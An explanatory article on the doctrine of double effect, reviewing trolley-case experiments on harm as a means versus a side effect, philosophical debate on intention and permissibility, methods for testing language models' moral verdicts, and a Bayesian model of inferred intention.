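# Intended means versus foreseen side effects in language model permissibility judgments

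## What double effect says and the cases used to test it

People often judge a harm less permissible when it is the means to a good end than when it is a foreseen side effect of pursuing that end. Two hospital stories show the difference. In each, five patients will die without treatment, and a sixth is in a nearby room, too ill to move. In the gas story, the doctors can save the five by manufacturing a gas, but the process will send lethal fumes into the sixth patient's room. In the serum story, the only cure is a serum made from a dead body, so the doctors send the same fumes into the room and make the serum from the corpse. In both stories, the doctors know beforehand that five people will live and one will die, but they need the death only in the serum story.

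The stories adapt two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot's essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give verdicts on stories of this kind. Do their verdicts change when the harm is a means rather than a side effect? If so, is it because the model judges that the agent intended the harm?

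### The conditions and their origin

The doctrine of double effect is the principle that a harm may be permissible as a proportionate, foreseen side effect where the same harm would be wrong if the agent intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces a traditional Catholic version with four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
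2. The agent does not will the bad effect, though the agent may permit it. If there is a way to get the good effect without the bad one, the agent should take it.
3. The good effect comes from the act at least as directly as the bad effect does. The bad effect must not produce the good one.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

The serum plan fails the third condition, because the death supplies the cure. The gas plan meets it, and the doctors must then ask whether five lives are a proportionate reason for causing one death. The need for a proportionate reason also explains why a doctor who relieves a dying patient's pain with a dose that may shorten life can appeal to the doctrine, but a doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine cannot, even if the death is equally unintended.

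In Catholic applications, the ban on intending an innocent person's death is absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weaker, secular reading, on which a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing it as a means. Experiments usually bear on this weaker reading, because it predicts a difference between two verdicts and leaves open whether either act is forbidden.

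Philosophers usually credit the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who asked whether a person may lawfully kill in self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The defender intends to stay alive, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". The defence is still unlawful if the defender uses more force than necessary. Aquinas held that only someone with public authority, such as a soldier in battle, may intend to kill, and then only for the public good.

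Modern discussion of the trolley cases starts from Foot, who compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge facing a riot. The driver can steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. The judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices would kill one person and save five, yet most people accept the driver's and reject the judge's. The doctrine offers an explanation, which is that the judge intends the death as a means while the driver only foresees it as a side effect. Foot illustrated the difference by imagining that the victim unexpectedly survives. If the man on the track escapes by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver has no reason to kill him, but if the innocent man's hanging fails, the judge must find another way to kill him.

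Foot nevertheless ended by giving the distinction a "quite subsidiary role", partly because of the gas case. The patient's death there is a side effect, since it is of no use to anybody, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot thought she could explain more of these verdicts by holding that the duty to avoid injuring people is stricter than the duty to bring them aid. Philosophers still dispute whether intention should matter to permissibility at all. But a reader who condemns both hospital plans can still find the serum plan worse, and experiments can measure that difference.

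### Means, side effects, intention and permission

A means is an outcome that must happen for the agent's plan to achieve its goal. A side effect is an outcome that the plan causes but does not need. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) represents the difference with two causal graphs. When the harm is a means, the graph is a chain in which the act causes the harm and the harm causes the good. When the harm is a side effect, the act is a common cause of both the good and the harm.

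An agent foresees an outcome if they expect it, and intends it if they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. An agent can do both, as the doctors in the serum story do with the death. An agent can also regret an outcome they intend, as a surgeon might when amputating a leg to save a life.

A permissibility judgment is a verdict on whether an act is morally allowed, not on how much the agent is to blame. Foot described merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and gravediggers, short of work, who passed on the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers intended the deaths, while the merchants only foresaw them. Someone who accepts double effect can still hold that both groups are murderers and equally wicked, because the doctrine claims only that it is sometimes permissible to knowingly cause a result that it would be wrong to aim at.

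*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) also separates blame from permissibility, by imagining a surgeon whose carelessness poisoned five patients, all of whom now need organs. The surgeon is to blame for their condition but still may not cut up a healthy visitor to save them. A study that asks how much blame an agent deserves therefore does not measure permissibility.

Two agents can expect the same deaths and intend different things. The usual illustration is a pair of pilots from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on intention, which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both want to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in order to terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the raid will also kill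 the children in the school next door. Strategic Bomber has worried a lot about this and decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. If someone evacuated the school the night before, Terror Bomber's plan would fail, but Strategic Bomber could still destroy the plant, without killing the children.

Bratman did not deny, however, that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. On his view, a person can do something intentionally without having intended it. "Did the pilot intend to kill the children?" and "Did the pilot kill the children intentionally?" are therefore different questions, which matters for anyone writing a questionnaire.

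Di Nucci objects that the story leaves the pilots' beliefs unclear. If both believe that killing children and destroying munitions would each weaken the enemy, Terror Bomber has chosen the worse of two workable plans, and that choice may explain the moral difference without double effect. If their beliefs differ, Strategic Bomber might also have bombed the school if he had shared Terror Bomber's beliefs. The objection also applies to experiments, where a fair comparison must hold the agent's beliefs and alternatives fixed.

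### Switch, footbridge and loop

Trolley cases make this easier, because the story can state the options and their results in a few lines.

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Foot's original version, the driver makes the choice. Thomson gave the choice to a bystander because a driver who does nothing drives into the five and kills them, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die.

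In the footbridge case, the agent stands on a bridge above the track next to a heavy person. If the agent pushed that person into the trolley's path, the body would stop the trolley before it reached the five people.

In the loop case, the agent again throws a switch, but the side track loops back to the main one. The trolley would still reach the five people if the loop were empty, but the person on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley.

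Thomson proposed a test for whether the agent is using the one person to save the five. The test asks whether the agent could still save the five if the one vanished just before the agent acted. In the switch case the bystander could, by turning the trolley onto the empty side track. In the loop and footbridge cases the rescue would fail.

| Cases compared | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
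| Switch and footbridge | One dies, five live | The hit becomes a means; the agent pushes a person instead of throwing a switch |
| Switch and loop | One dies, five live; the agent throws a switch and touches nobody | The hit becomes a means; the track has an extra section |
| Loop and footbridge | One dies, five live; the hit is a means | The agent pushes a person instead of throwing a switch |

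Switch and footbridge are the most famous pair of cases, but they are a poor test of double effect because they also differ in other ways. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) pointed out that the agent on the footbridge makes physical contact with the victim. They also thought that the push introduces a new threat, whereas the switch redirects an existing one. Thomson, by contrast, described the push as making the same trolley threaten one person instead of the five. On either description, the push involves physical contact, so someone who condemns it may be reacting to that contact.

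The loop case is the closer comparison with switch, because the agent performs the same movement at the same distance from the victim. Thomson, who devised it, thought that the bystander may turn the trolley there too and that a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference. But the loop case changes the track as well as the role of the harm. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote two further cases as a matched pair, meaning two versions of a story that differ only in the factor under test. In both, the agent throws a switch and the same numbers of people are at risk, so only the role of the harm differs. One way to build such a pair is to put a boulder on the loop behind the person in one version. The boulder would stop the trolley anyway, so the plan no longer needs anyone to be standing there.

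In both the loop and footbridge cases, the plan works only if the trolley hits the person, but the person does not strictly have to die. An agent could therefore claim not to intend the death. Foot mocked this defence by imagining cavers who dynamite a man stuck in the exit and explain that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have no agreed solution to it. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), which presents a Bayesian model of these judgments, treats the hit in the loop case as intended and the death as unintended. Answers to an intention question may therefore depend on whether the question is about the hit or the death.

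### How researchers question a language model

A language model generates text one word piece, or token, at a time, choosing each from among likely continuations. In pretraining, its developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which very probably includes many discussions of trolley problems. In fine-tuning, they train it further to follow instructions and give the kinds of answer they want. Researchers then send the model a prompt containing the story, the question and the required form of answer. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, presents the footbridge story in four sentences, followed by two actions and an instruction to choose one and justify the choice. The same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers usually send it several times. A setting called temperature controls this variation. At 0 the model nearly always takes the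 most likely continuation, and at 1 it draws on a broader range. Fränken and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1, collecting 20 answers per prompt from GPT-4 and five from Claude 2, and treated the models as simulated participants. Many newer models also have a reasoning mode, in which they generate text before answering. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched this mode on and off in five models. With it on, the average length of the reasoning varied widely, from 33 tokens in one model to 2,639 in another.

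How a study handles refusals and words its prompts can change the results. *CORDA* counts a refusal as choosing the default outcome, which on the footbridge means leaving the person unpushed. Madur excluded the 37 of 3,000 calls that failed or returned an unreadable answer. A model that often declines to answer would appear firmly opposed to pushing under the first rule but would only contribute less data under the second. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), one model's share of "Yes" answers on the trolley problem fell from 100% to 88% when the only change to the prompt was reversing the order of "yes or no". A gap of that size between a switch story and a loop story could easily be mistaken for an effect of the harm's role.

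### Three separate questions

To test whether the verdict shifts, a researcher gives the model both halves of a matched pair and compares its permissibility answers. A shift alone is weak evidence that the model is responding to intention, because it might be responding to a word such as "push" or reproducing what people have written about a famous case.

Fränken and colleagues asked for separate ratings of permissibility and intention on each story. A permissibility rating alone doesn't show whether the model attributes a different intention to the agent. A model could judge that the agent intended the hit in the loop case but not in the switch case, and still permit both acts because five is more than one.

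Whether the attributed intention explains the verdict is the hardest question to settle, because the two ratings can change together without either causing the other. Fränken and colleagues also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway, which could separately lower the intention rating and raise the permissibility rating. Asking the language model for its reasons does not settle the question. Hauser and colleagues distinguish the principles that operate in people's judgments from those people express when asked to justify them, and a language model's stated reason may likewise have little to do with what produced its verdict. A better test needs a definite prediction of how much the verdict should change when the inferred intention changes. The model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues provides such a prediction. It uses the agent's choice to estimate the probability that the agent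 intended harm, then combines that probability with the number of lives saved and lost to predict the verdict.

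## How people judge harm used as a means, and whether intention should count

People judge a harm less permissible when it is a means, but the difference is small once the stories match in other respects. Hauser and colleagues put trolley stories to about 5,000 visitors to a website in 2003 and 2004 and asked whether each act was morally permissible. They compared only the first story each visitor judged, to keep earlier answers from affecting later ones. In the switch case 89% of people permitted the act, and in the footbridge case 11% did, a difference of 78 percentage points. In the matched pair, the difference was 16 points. When the man on the side track was himself the heavy object that would slow the train, 56% said the bystander, Ned, could permissibly throw the switch. When the man stood in front of a heavy object that would slow the train anyway, 72% said the same of the bystander,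 Oscar.

The difference between Ned and Oscar appeared in all 16 groups that were large enough to test, divided by age, gender, religion, education and exposure to moral philosophy. It was 25 points among people who had studied moral philosophy and 13 among those who had not. But only 5.8% of people who judged both stories in one sitting gave them different verdicts, presumably because the wording was so similar. A language model that gets each story in a fresh conversation should be compared with people who read only one, and a model that gets both in one prompt should be compared with people who judged both.

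### The size of the effect

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used finer ratings and more stories. Their 332 participants rated acts on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each of three principles: that harm is worse when someone causes it by acting than by failing to act, worse as a means than as a side effect, and worse with physical contact than without.

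In one set of stories, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, and the man's body slows it in time to save five people. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man in front of it there. People rated Evan's act half a point lower than Dennis's. Frank does what Evan does, but pushes the man with his own hands, and people rated his act 1.07 points lower than Evan's.

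All six means pairs differed in the predicted direction. The drop was half a point or less in five of them and 1.12 points in the sixth, a story about burning. The effects ranged from 0.15 to 0.70 standard deviations. The average drop was just under half a point, about the same as for contact and half as large as for acting.

Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. In two studies of the loop case and its boulder version, the same share of people permitted each act, 89% in one study and 77% in the other. Feltz and May therefore pooled 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants, in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (2017). They separated studies in which the means story added physical contact, as the footbridge case does, from those in which it did not.

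Without that added contact, the means effect was 0.24 standard deviations when the same people rated both kinds of story and 0.41 when different people did. With it, the effects were 0.71 and 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts without added contact, the odds of permitting the act were 2.18 times as high when the harm was a side effect. If 72% of people permit a harm as a side effect, that ratio implies that about 54% would permit it as a means, close to what Hauser and colleagues found.

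The effect without contact is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.05 to 0.42 and 0.02 to 0.80. An average can also hide disagreement between people. Feltz and May point out that a difference of about half a standard deviation would also result if half of people drew the distinction strongly and the other half ignored it. A language model could therefore match the average without resembling either group.

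### Contact, force and country

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Pushing Moral Buttons* that people object to personal force in the footbridge case, rather than to physical contact as such. Force is personal when the force that strikes the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Each participant read one of four versions of the story. Acceptability ratings did not reliably change with whether the agent pushed the man with his hands or a pole, or with whether he opened a trapdoor from beside the victim or from a distance. But people rated pushing with the pole 0.40 standard deviations less acceptable than opening the trapdoor from the same spot. The pattern was the same in a story about a speedboat that must shed a passenger to reach five drowning swimmers. Shoving the passenger out by hand or with an oar scored about 2.3 on the seven-point scale, while accelerating so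 that the passenger tumbled off the back scored 3.3.

Greene and colleagues then varied personal force and the role of the harm together across four stories. Two were the loop case and a version with a heavy weight behind the victim. In the other two, a man blocked a narrow footbridge that the agent had to cross to reach a switch. In one, the agent knocked the man off as a side effect of running across. In the other, he had to push the man aside first. Only the story with the push drew lower ratings. The loop case and its weighted version were rated about the same. They suggested that using harm as a means may matter only in combination with something else, such as personal force.

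They also offered an explanation for the earlier result with Ned and Oscar. Ned's story calls the man a "heavy object" and Oscar's does not, so the pair differs in more than the role of the harm. Readers may simply have disliked hearing a man described as an object. A pair of prompts can match in causal structure and still differ in a phrase that affects the verdict.

Their second analysis, however, suggests that the means effect occurs even without personal force. They sorted 19 stories from the 2006 study by whether the agent used such force. Without it, the average rating was 4.25 for side effects and 3.58 for means. With it, the averages were 4.53 and 2.92. The difference was therefore 0.67 points without force and more than twice that with it. The missing effect in the loop stories is also weaker evidence than it looks. Feltz and May estimated the difference there at -0.02 standard deviations,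 with an interval from -0.30 to 0.26, which leaves room for a small effect like the one they found overall.

Most of these participants spoke English, and most were American. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. They reported Bayes factors and called evidence strong only when the factor was above 10. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not.

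Personal force lowered ratings in all three clusters. The evidence that force strengthens the means effect was overwhelming in the Western cluster (a Bayes factor of about 150 billion), just short of the threshold in the Southern one (9.4) and absent in the Eastern one (0.6). But the researchers had planned for 1,800 people per cluster in this part of the study and got only 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern, so they could easily have missed a real effect in either.

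Bago and colleagues also found strong evidence in every cluster for a means effect without personal force, by comparing the ordinary switch case with a footbridge case in which a switch drops the victim onto the track. This comparison is less exact than the one between the Ned and Oscar cases, because dropping someone off a bridge may seem like a separate harm, as Greene and colleagues had suggested.

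The sample shrank partly because the main analysis excluded participants who already knew dilemmas of this kind, more than half of the total. When the researchers included them, the interaction between force and means was as large or larger, so familiarity with the trolley problem did not eliminate the pattern, at least in people.

### What people can say about their own verdicts

Cushman and colleagues also showed participants two stories side by side, reminded them which act they had judged more permissible, and asked why. They did this only when the participant's ratings fitted the principle under test. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even if it was not the one the researchers had in mind. The table gives the share of the 526 justifications with each feature. One justification could have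 several.

| The justification contained | Acting or failing to act | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference that could explain the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| An admission of uncertainty | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| A denial that the stories differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| An added assumption or a claimed mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

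About two thirds of the justifications for the means pairs failed a lenient test. Some people said they must have clicked the wrong button. If all of these claims had been honest, they should have been equally common for every principle. But claimed mistakes and added assumptions together followed 9% of judgments on means and contact pairs and 5% on action pairs. Cushman and colleagues concluded that people made up some of these mistakes and assumptions because they could not explain their own ratings.

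Hauser and colleagues got a similar result for switch and footbridge. Of the 330 people whose explanations they could classify, 30% gave a sufficient explanation. The share was 41% among those who had read moral philosophy and 27% among those who had not. Hardly anyone had judged the Ned and Oscar stories differently in one sitting, so the researchers wrote to earlier visitors and showed them the other story, on average 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 68 permitted Oscar's act and condemned Ned's. The researchers set aside blank answers and those that added facts to the story, which left 23 explanations. Three of these were sufficient, but with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 34%.

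These figures limit what anyone can conclude from a language model's stated reasons. Most people whose verdicts follow the distinction don't mention it, so a model that doesn't mention it may still be sensitive to it. A fluent statement of double effect wouldn't prove much either, since a model can learn to write one from philosophy texts. Offering a list of principles would not help much. Hauser and colleagues expected that people might recognise the right principle on a list, but thought this could just as well be rationalisation after the fact.

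### An explanation without intention

If people cannot say that they are responding to intention, they may be responding to something else. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, proposed that people's judgments depend on whether the agent acts on the threat, as in redirecting a trolley, or on the potential victim, as in moving a person into the trolley's path.

On Waldmann and Dieterich's account, people assess an act by comparing what happens to its target with and without the act. When the target is the trolley, they compare a trolley that kills five with one that kills one, and the act looks good. When the target is a person, they compare that person living with that person dying. The five who would be saved are in the background and get less weight, which Waldmann and Dieterich call intervention myopia.

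Their first experiment used four dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Someone can save them by throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, or, in the other version, by throwing one guest onto the bomb. The other dilemmas involved a train, a virus and a torpedo. Participants tended to recommend acting on the threat and to advise against acting on the victim, a very large difference of 1.71 standard deviations. But acting on the victim also meant using that person as a means, so the doctrine of double effect predicts the same result.

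The second experiment tested double effect against intervention myopia. A train is heading for a bus with ten passengers, and an agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit a bus with two passengers. In another version, the side track loops back, so the ten escape only because the bus with two passengers stops the train. The two passengers are then a means, but the agent still acts on the train. Double effect predicts a lower rating for the loop, whereas intervention myopia predicts no difference. In Feltz and May's reanalysis, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from -0.33 to 0.54. In a third version, where someone pushes the smaller bus into the train's path, ratings again dropped.

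Intervention myopia fits that experiment and the loop result of Greene and colleagues well, but it cannot explain every result. The trapdoor and the pole both act on the victim, yet people rated using the pole less acceptable. Running into a man on a narrow footbridge also changes the victim's path, and people found it as acceptable as diverting a trolley. Greene and colleagues allow that Waldmann and Dieterich may have meant only intended interventions. The collision would then not be a counterexample, but the explanation would depend on intention again. Ned and Oscar both act on a train, so something else must explain the 16-point difference between them, perhaps the role of the harm or the phrase "heavy object".

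The pooled estimate of 0.24 to 0.41 standard deviations doesn't settle the dispute. Feltz and May sorted studies by physical contact and not by what the agent acted on, so some of that effect could be due to where the agent intervened. The most direct evidence comes from studies of loop stories, and their results conflict.

Some independent evidence suggests that intention plays a role. Cushman and Young (2011) showed that whether harm is a means or a side effect also changes people's nonmoral judgments about an act, and provided evidence that it affects moral verdicts through those judgments. According to Feltz and May, that study and two others found that people see harm as more intentional when it is a means. An experiment on language models can test for the same indirect effect only if it holds the target of the action fixed and measures attributed intention separately.

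### Whether intention should count

Even if people do respond to intention, they might be wrong to. Philosophers disagree about whether they should, even when they agree about what happens in each story.

The philosopher Warren Quinn offered an influential defence of double effect in a 1989 essay, which distinguished two ways of harming people. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves someone in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and that involvement harms them. In indirect agency, the agent harms someone without intending to use them in this way. Quinn held that direct agency needs a stronger justification, but he did not claim that it is always wrong.

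Quinn argues that a person who dies as a side effect can complain that the agent gave too little weight to their life, while a person used as a means can also complain that the agent treated them as material for someone else's plans. His version also avoids the problem of closeness, because direct agency requires only that the agent in the loop case intended to involve the man in the collision, not that the agent intended the man's death.

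Quinn also thought it worse to benefit from a victim's presence than to remove a victim who is in the way. In the footbridge case, the agent benefits from the man's presence because the rescue needs his body. Pushing a man aside to reach a switch only removes an obstacle, since the agent would have been better off if nobody had been there.

Thomson came to think that intention has no bearing on permissibility. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagined a pilot who asks whether he may drop bombs that will destroy a munitions factory and kill the children in a nearby hospital. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that this depends on which of the two results he would be aiming at. To find the answer, he needs to consider the factory, the children and the war rather than his own intentions.

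Thomson later made the same point about a doctor and a dying patient in severe pain. Suppose that a doctor may give a lethal dose of a painkiller if the intention is only to relieve the pain, but the only doctor available would give it in order to kill. If permissibility depended on intention, the patient would have to go on suffering because of what this doctor intends. Thomson concluded that defenders of double effect confuse judging the person with judging the act. The malicious doctor is a worse person than the kind one, but both may give the injection.

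T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), explained why the mistake is tempting. A moral principle can guide someone who is deciding what to do, or serve as a standard for criticising how they decided. Permissibility concerns the first use and usually depends on facts about the situation, while intention matters to the second. On this view, terror bombing is wrong because killing civilians is not the kind of military advantage that can justify deadly force, whatever the pilot intends. Scanlon accepted that intention sometimes matters indirectly, as when someone pretends to be a friend or when a bad intention makes further harm likely.

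A defender of double effect can reply that agents choose plans, and that a plan includes what the agent will do if things go wrong. Terror Bomber would have to find the children again if they moved, whereas Strategic Bomber would not. An agent who asks whether they may adopt a plan is therefore considering their future actions rather than examining their motives. Scanlon answers that the intention then matters only as a sign of later acts, which would be wrong in their own right. The doctor is a harder case for the defender, who would naturally reply that the doctor may inject because a permissible plan is available, to relieve the pain, and that the doctor should adopt that one. But this comes close to admitting that the injection itself is permissible whatever the doctor intends.

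Quinn's point about the victim is harder for Thomson and Scanlon to dismiss. They can say that a victim who objects to being used is complaining about the agent's attitude. But the rescue depends on the man's body only in Ned's story, not in Oscar's, and that is a fact about the tracks that anyone could check. Someone could therefore agree with Thomson that the agent's state of mind is irrelevant and still hold that it is worse to save people by means of another person's body.

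Experimental stories like Ned's and Oscar's change the causal role of the harm, and the agent's likely intention changes with it. Thomson's examples change only the intention and keep the causes and results fixed. A person or a language model could respond to the first kind of change but not the second. To show that intention itself affects a verdict, an experiment would need to include pairs like Thomson's, such as two doctors who give the same injection for different reasons.

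### Matching people and judging correctly

Whether a language model's judgments match people's is a separate question from whether they are right. To match people, a model should permit a harm slightly less often when it is a means than when it is a side effect, and the drop should be larger when the agent uses personal force. A model that permitted Oscar's act and almost always condemned Ned's would overstate the human pattern. A model that treated the two acts alike would be inconsistent with the results of Hauser and colleagues but consistent with those of several other studies.

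If the aim is to judge correctly, the same answers should be assessed differently. Quinn would expect a good judge to see a stronger objection to Ned's act than to Oscar's. Thomson, who accepted turning the trolley in the loop case, would see no error in a model that permitted both. Neither gives any reason to think that killing a man with a pole is worse than killing him with a trapdoor, so a model that copied people on this point might well judge less correctly, even though its answers would be closer to theirs.

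Thomson came to reject even the most popular verdict, that the bystander in the switch case may divert the trolley. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she argued that people who would not give up their own life for the five may not sacrifice someone else's. Hauser and colleagues found that 89% of people think diverting the trolley is permissible, so a test that scored language models by their agreement with the majority would mark Thomson's answer as wrong.

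## How the Bayesian model separates intended from foreseen outcomes

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues test whether an agent intended an outcome by removing it from the agent's decision and checking whether the agent would still make the same choice. A bystander who wants to save five people would throw the switch whether or not the man on the side track died, so his death is a side effect. If the five were not there, the bystander would have no reason to throw the switch, so the bystander intended to save them.

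The model makes this test exact by representing the decision as an influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the agent's choices, states of the world and sources of utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values a result. This part of the model assumes that the observer already knows the agent's values and beliefs. A second part drops that assumption and estimates the agent's values from the choice.

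### The switch case as a diagram

The diagram for the switch case starts with a choice node for whether the agent throws the switch. An arrow runs from it to a state node for the track the trolley takes. From there, arrows run to two more state nodes, one for whether the trolley hits the five and one for whether it hits the man on the side track. Each of these leads to a node for whether the people die, which leads to a utility node. The value of a state or utility node depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it.

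Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues count each life as one unit. If the agent throws the switch, the utility node for the five has the value 5 and the node for the one has -1. Any departure from the default, which here is doing nothing, also carries a small penalty. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), a doctoral thesis that extends the model, sets this penalty at 0.05. If doing nothing scores 0, throwing the switch scores 5 - 1 - 0.05 = 3.95.

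A policy is a setting of all the agent's choices, and the agent ranks policies by expected utility. This is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(σ) = Σ P(z | σ) × U(z)

Here σ is a policy and z is an outcome, meaning a complete set of values for the nodes in the diagram. U(z) is the sum of the utility nodes. To get P(z | σ), the probability of the outcome under the policy, one multiplies together the probabilities of the state nodes' values, each given the values of its parents. The best policy, σ*, has the highest expected utility:

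σ* = argmax EU(σ)

In the switch case, nothing is uncertain. Each policy has one possible outcome, and the best policy is to throw the switch.

The next step identifies what the agent foresees. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues define the best foreseen outcome, F, as the one with the largest product of utility and probability under the best policy:

F = argmax U(z) × P(z | σ*)

In the switch case, F is the outcome in which the five live and the trolley hits and kills the man. The agent therefore foresees his death, and the removal test shows whether they also intended it.

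### The removal test

On this definition, an intention is a set of nodes, with their values, that meets three conditions:

1. The nodes have the values they take in F.
2. Removing the nodes from the diagram would change the agent's best policy.
3. The set is minimal, meaning that removing only some of its nodes would not change the policy.

The table applies the second condition to the switch and loop cases, using the cost of 0.05.

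| Case | Removed from the diagram | Score for throwing | Score for doing nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Nothing | 3.95 | 0 | Throw |
| Switch | The man's death | 4.95 | 0 | Throw |
| Switch | The hit on the man | 4.95 | 0 | Throw |
| Switch | The survival of the five | -1.05 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Loop | Nothing | 3.95 | 0 | Throw |
| Loop | The man's death | 4.95 | 0 | Throw |
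| Loop | The hit on the man | -0.05 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Loop | The survival of the five | -1.05 | 0 | Do nothing |

In the switch case, the agent would throw the switch whether or not the trolley hit and killed the man, so the hit and the death are both side effects. In the loop case, the agent would have lost 0.05 and achieved nothing if the trolley had missed the man, so the agent intended the hit. But the agent did not intend the death, because the man would have stopped the trolley even if he had survived the collision.

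The two diagrams differ by one arrow, which in the loop case runs from the trolley hitting the man to whether the five survive. Putting a boulder behind the man removes that arrow, so hitting him becomes a side effect again and the test separates Ned's story from Oscar's. But the test gives the same result for the footbridge case as for the loop case, since pushing the man also saves the five only because the trolley hits him. The diagram has no node for physical contact or personal force, so the test cannot explain why adding them makes people's judgments much harsher.

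Without the third condition, which requires the removed set to be minimal, a side effect could count as intended when the analyst removed it together with a real reason. In the switch case, removing both the survival of the five and the man's death would change the choice, because throwing the switch would then score -0.05. But removing the survival of the five is enough to change the choice, so the larger set is not minimal and the man's death does not count as intended.

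Some minimal sets contain two separate reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine that the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. The agent would throw the switch to save the five even if the man survived, and would throw it to stop the man even if the five were not there. The agent's choice changes only if both reasons are removed, so the agent intends both to save the five and to kill the man.

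### Why an unwanted side effect cannot change the choice

The table shows that removing the man's death from the switch case makes throwing the switch more attractive. The same is true of any harm that the agent dislikes and does not need. Suppose a harm lowers the agent's utility by h whenever it occurs, and nothing else the agent values depends on it. Its probability is p* under the chosen policy and p under some alternative. Removing the harm raises the expected utility of the chosen policy by h × p* and that of the alternative by h × p. If p* is at least as large as p, the chosen policy gains at least as much as the alternative, so the agent still prefers it.

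The size of h does not affect this argument. The test gives the same result for an agent who barely cares about the victim and one who agonises over the death, provided that both still choose to act, because it identifies only what the agent acted for.

The argument fails if an alternative would have made the harm more likely. Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs. The first has a benefit of 4 and a 10% chance of a reaction that lowers utility by 5, so its expected utility is 3.5. The second has a benefit of 5 and a 50% chance of the same reaction, so its expected utility is 2.5. The doctor chooses the first drug, but would choose the second if the reaction were impossible. The test is still correct, because the patient has no reaction in the best foreseen outcome for the first drug, which shows that the doctor intended to avoid one.

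Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, proposes a similar test for observed behaviour. Someone who puts coins into a coffee machine gets coffee, becomes poorer and wastes resources. To learn which effects the person wants, an observer can ask whether they would keep putting coins in if the machine stopped wasting resources. The observer needs to vary the effects of the action, whereas studies of ordinary causes usually control for what came before it.

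### A plan with two switches

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues devised the side-side track case to show why the test applies to policies rather than single acts. The trolley is heading for one person on the main track. One switch would send it onto a side track with five people on it, and a second switch further along would send it from there onto an empty track. On its own, throwing the first switch seems terrible because it sends the trolley toward five people instead of one. It makes sense only if the agent plans to throw the second switch too.

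| Policy | Who dies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Throw neither switch | The one | 0 |
| Throw only the first | The five | 1 - 5 - 0.05 = -4.05 |
| Throw only the second | The one | -0.05 |
| Throw both | Nobody | 1 - 0.10 = 0.90 |

The best policy is to throw both switches. If the one person were not there, the agent would throw neither, so it intended to save that person. If the five were not there, the agent would throw only the first switch, for a score of 0.95, so it also intended to keep the five safe. This second result depends on the small penalty for acting, without which throwing one switch and throwing both would tie.

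In the thesis, Kleiman-Weiner tested this case on 198 people. The side track held either two or five people, and the agent knew that the second switch had a 0%, 40%, 90% or 100% chance of being broken. Participants read whether the agent had thrown the first switch, but not what the agent did next. The more deaths the agent could expect, the less permissible participants found the choice. They also strongly condemned agents who did nothing when the second switch was certain to work.

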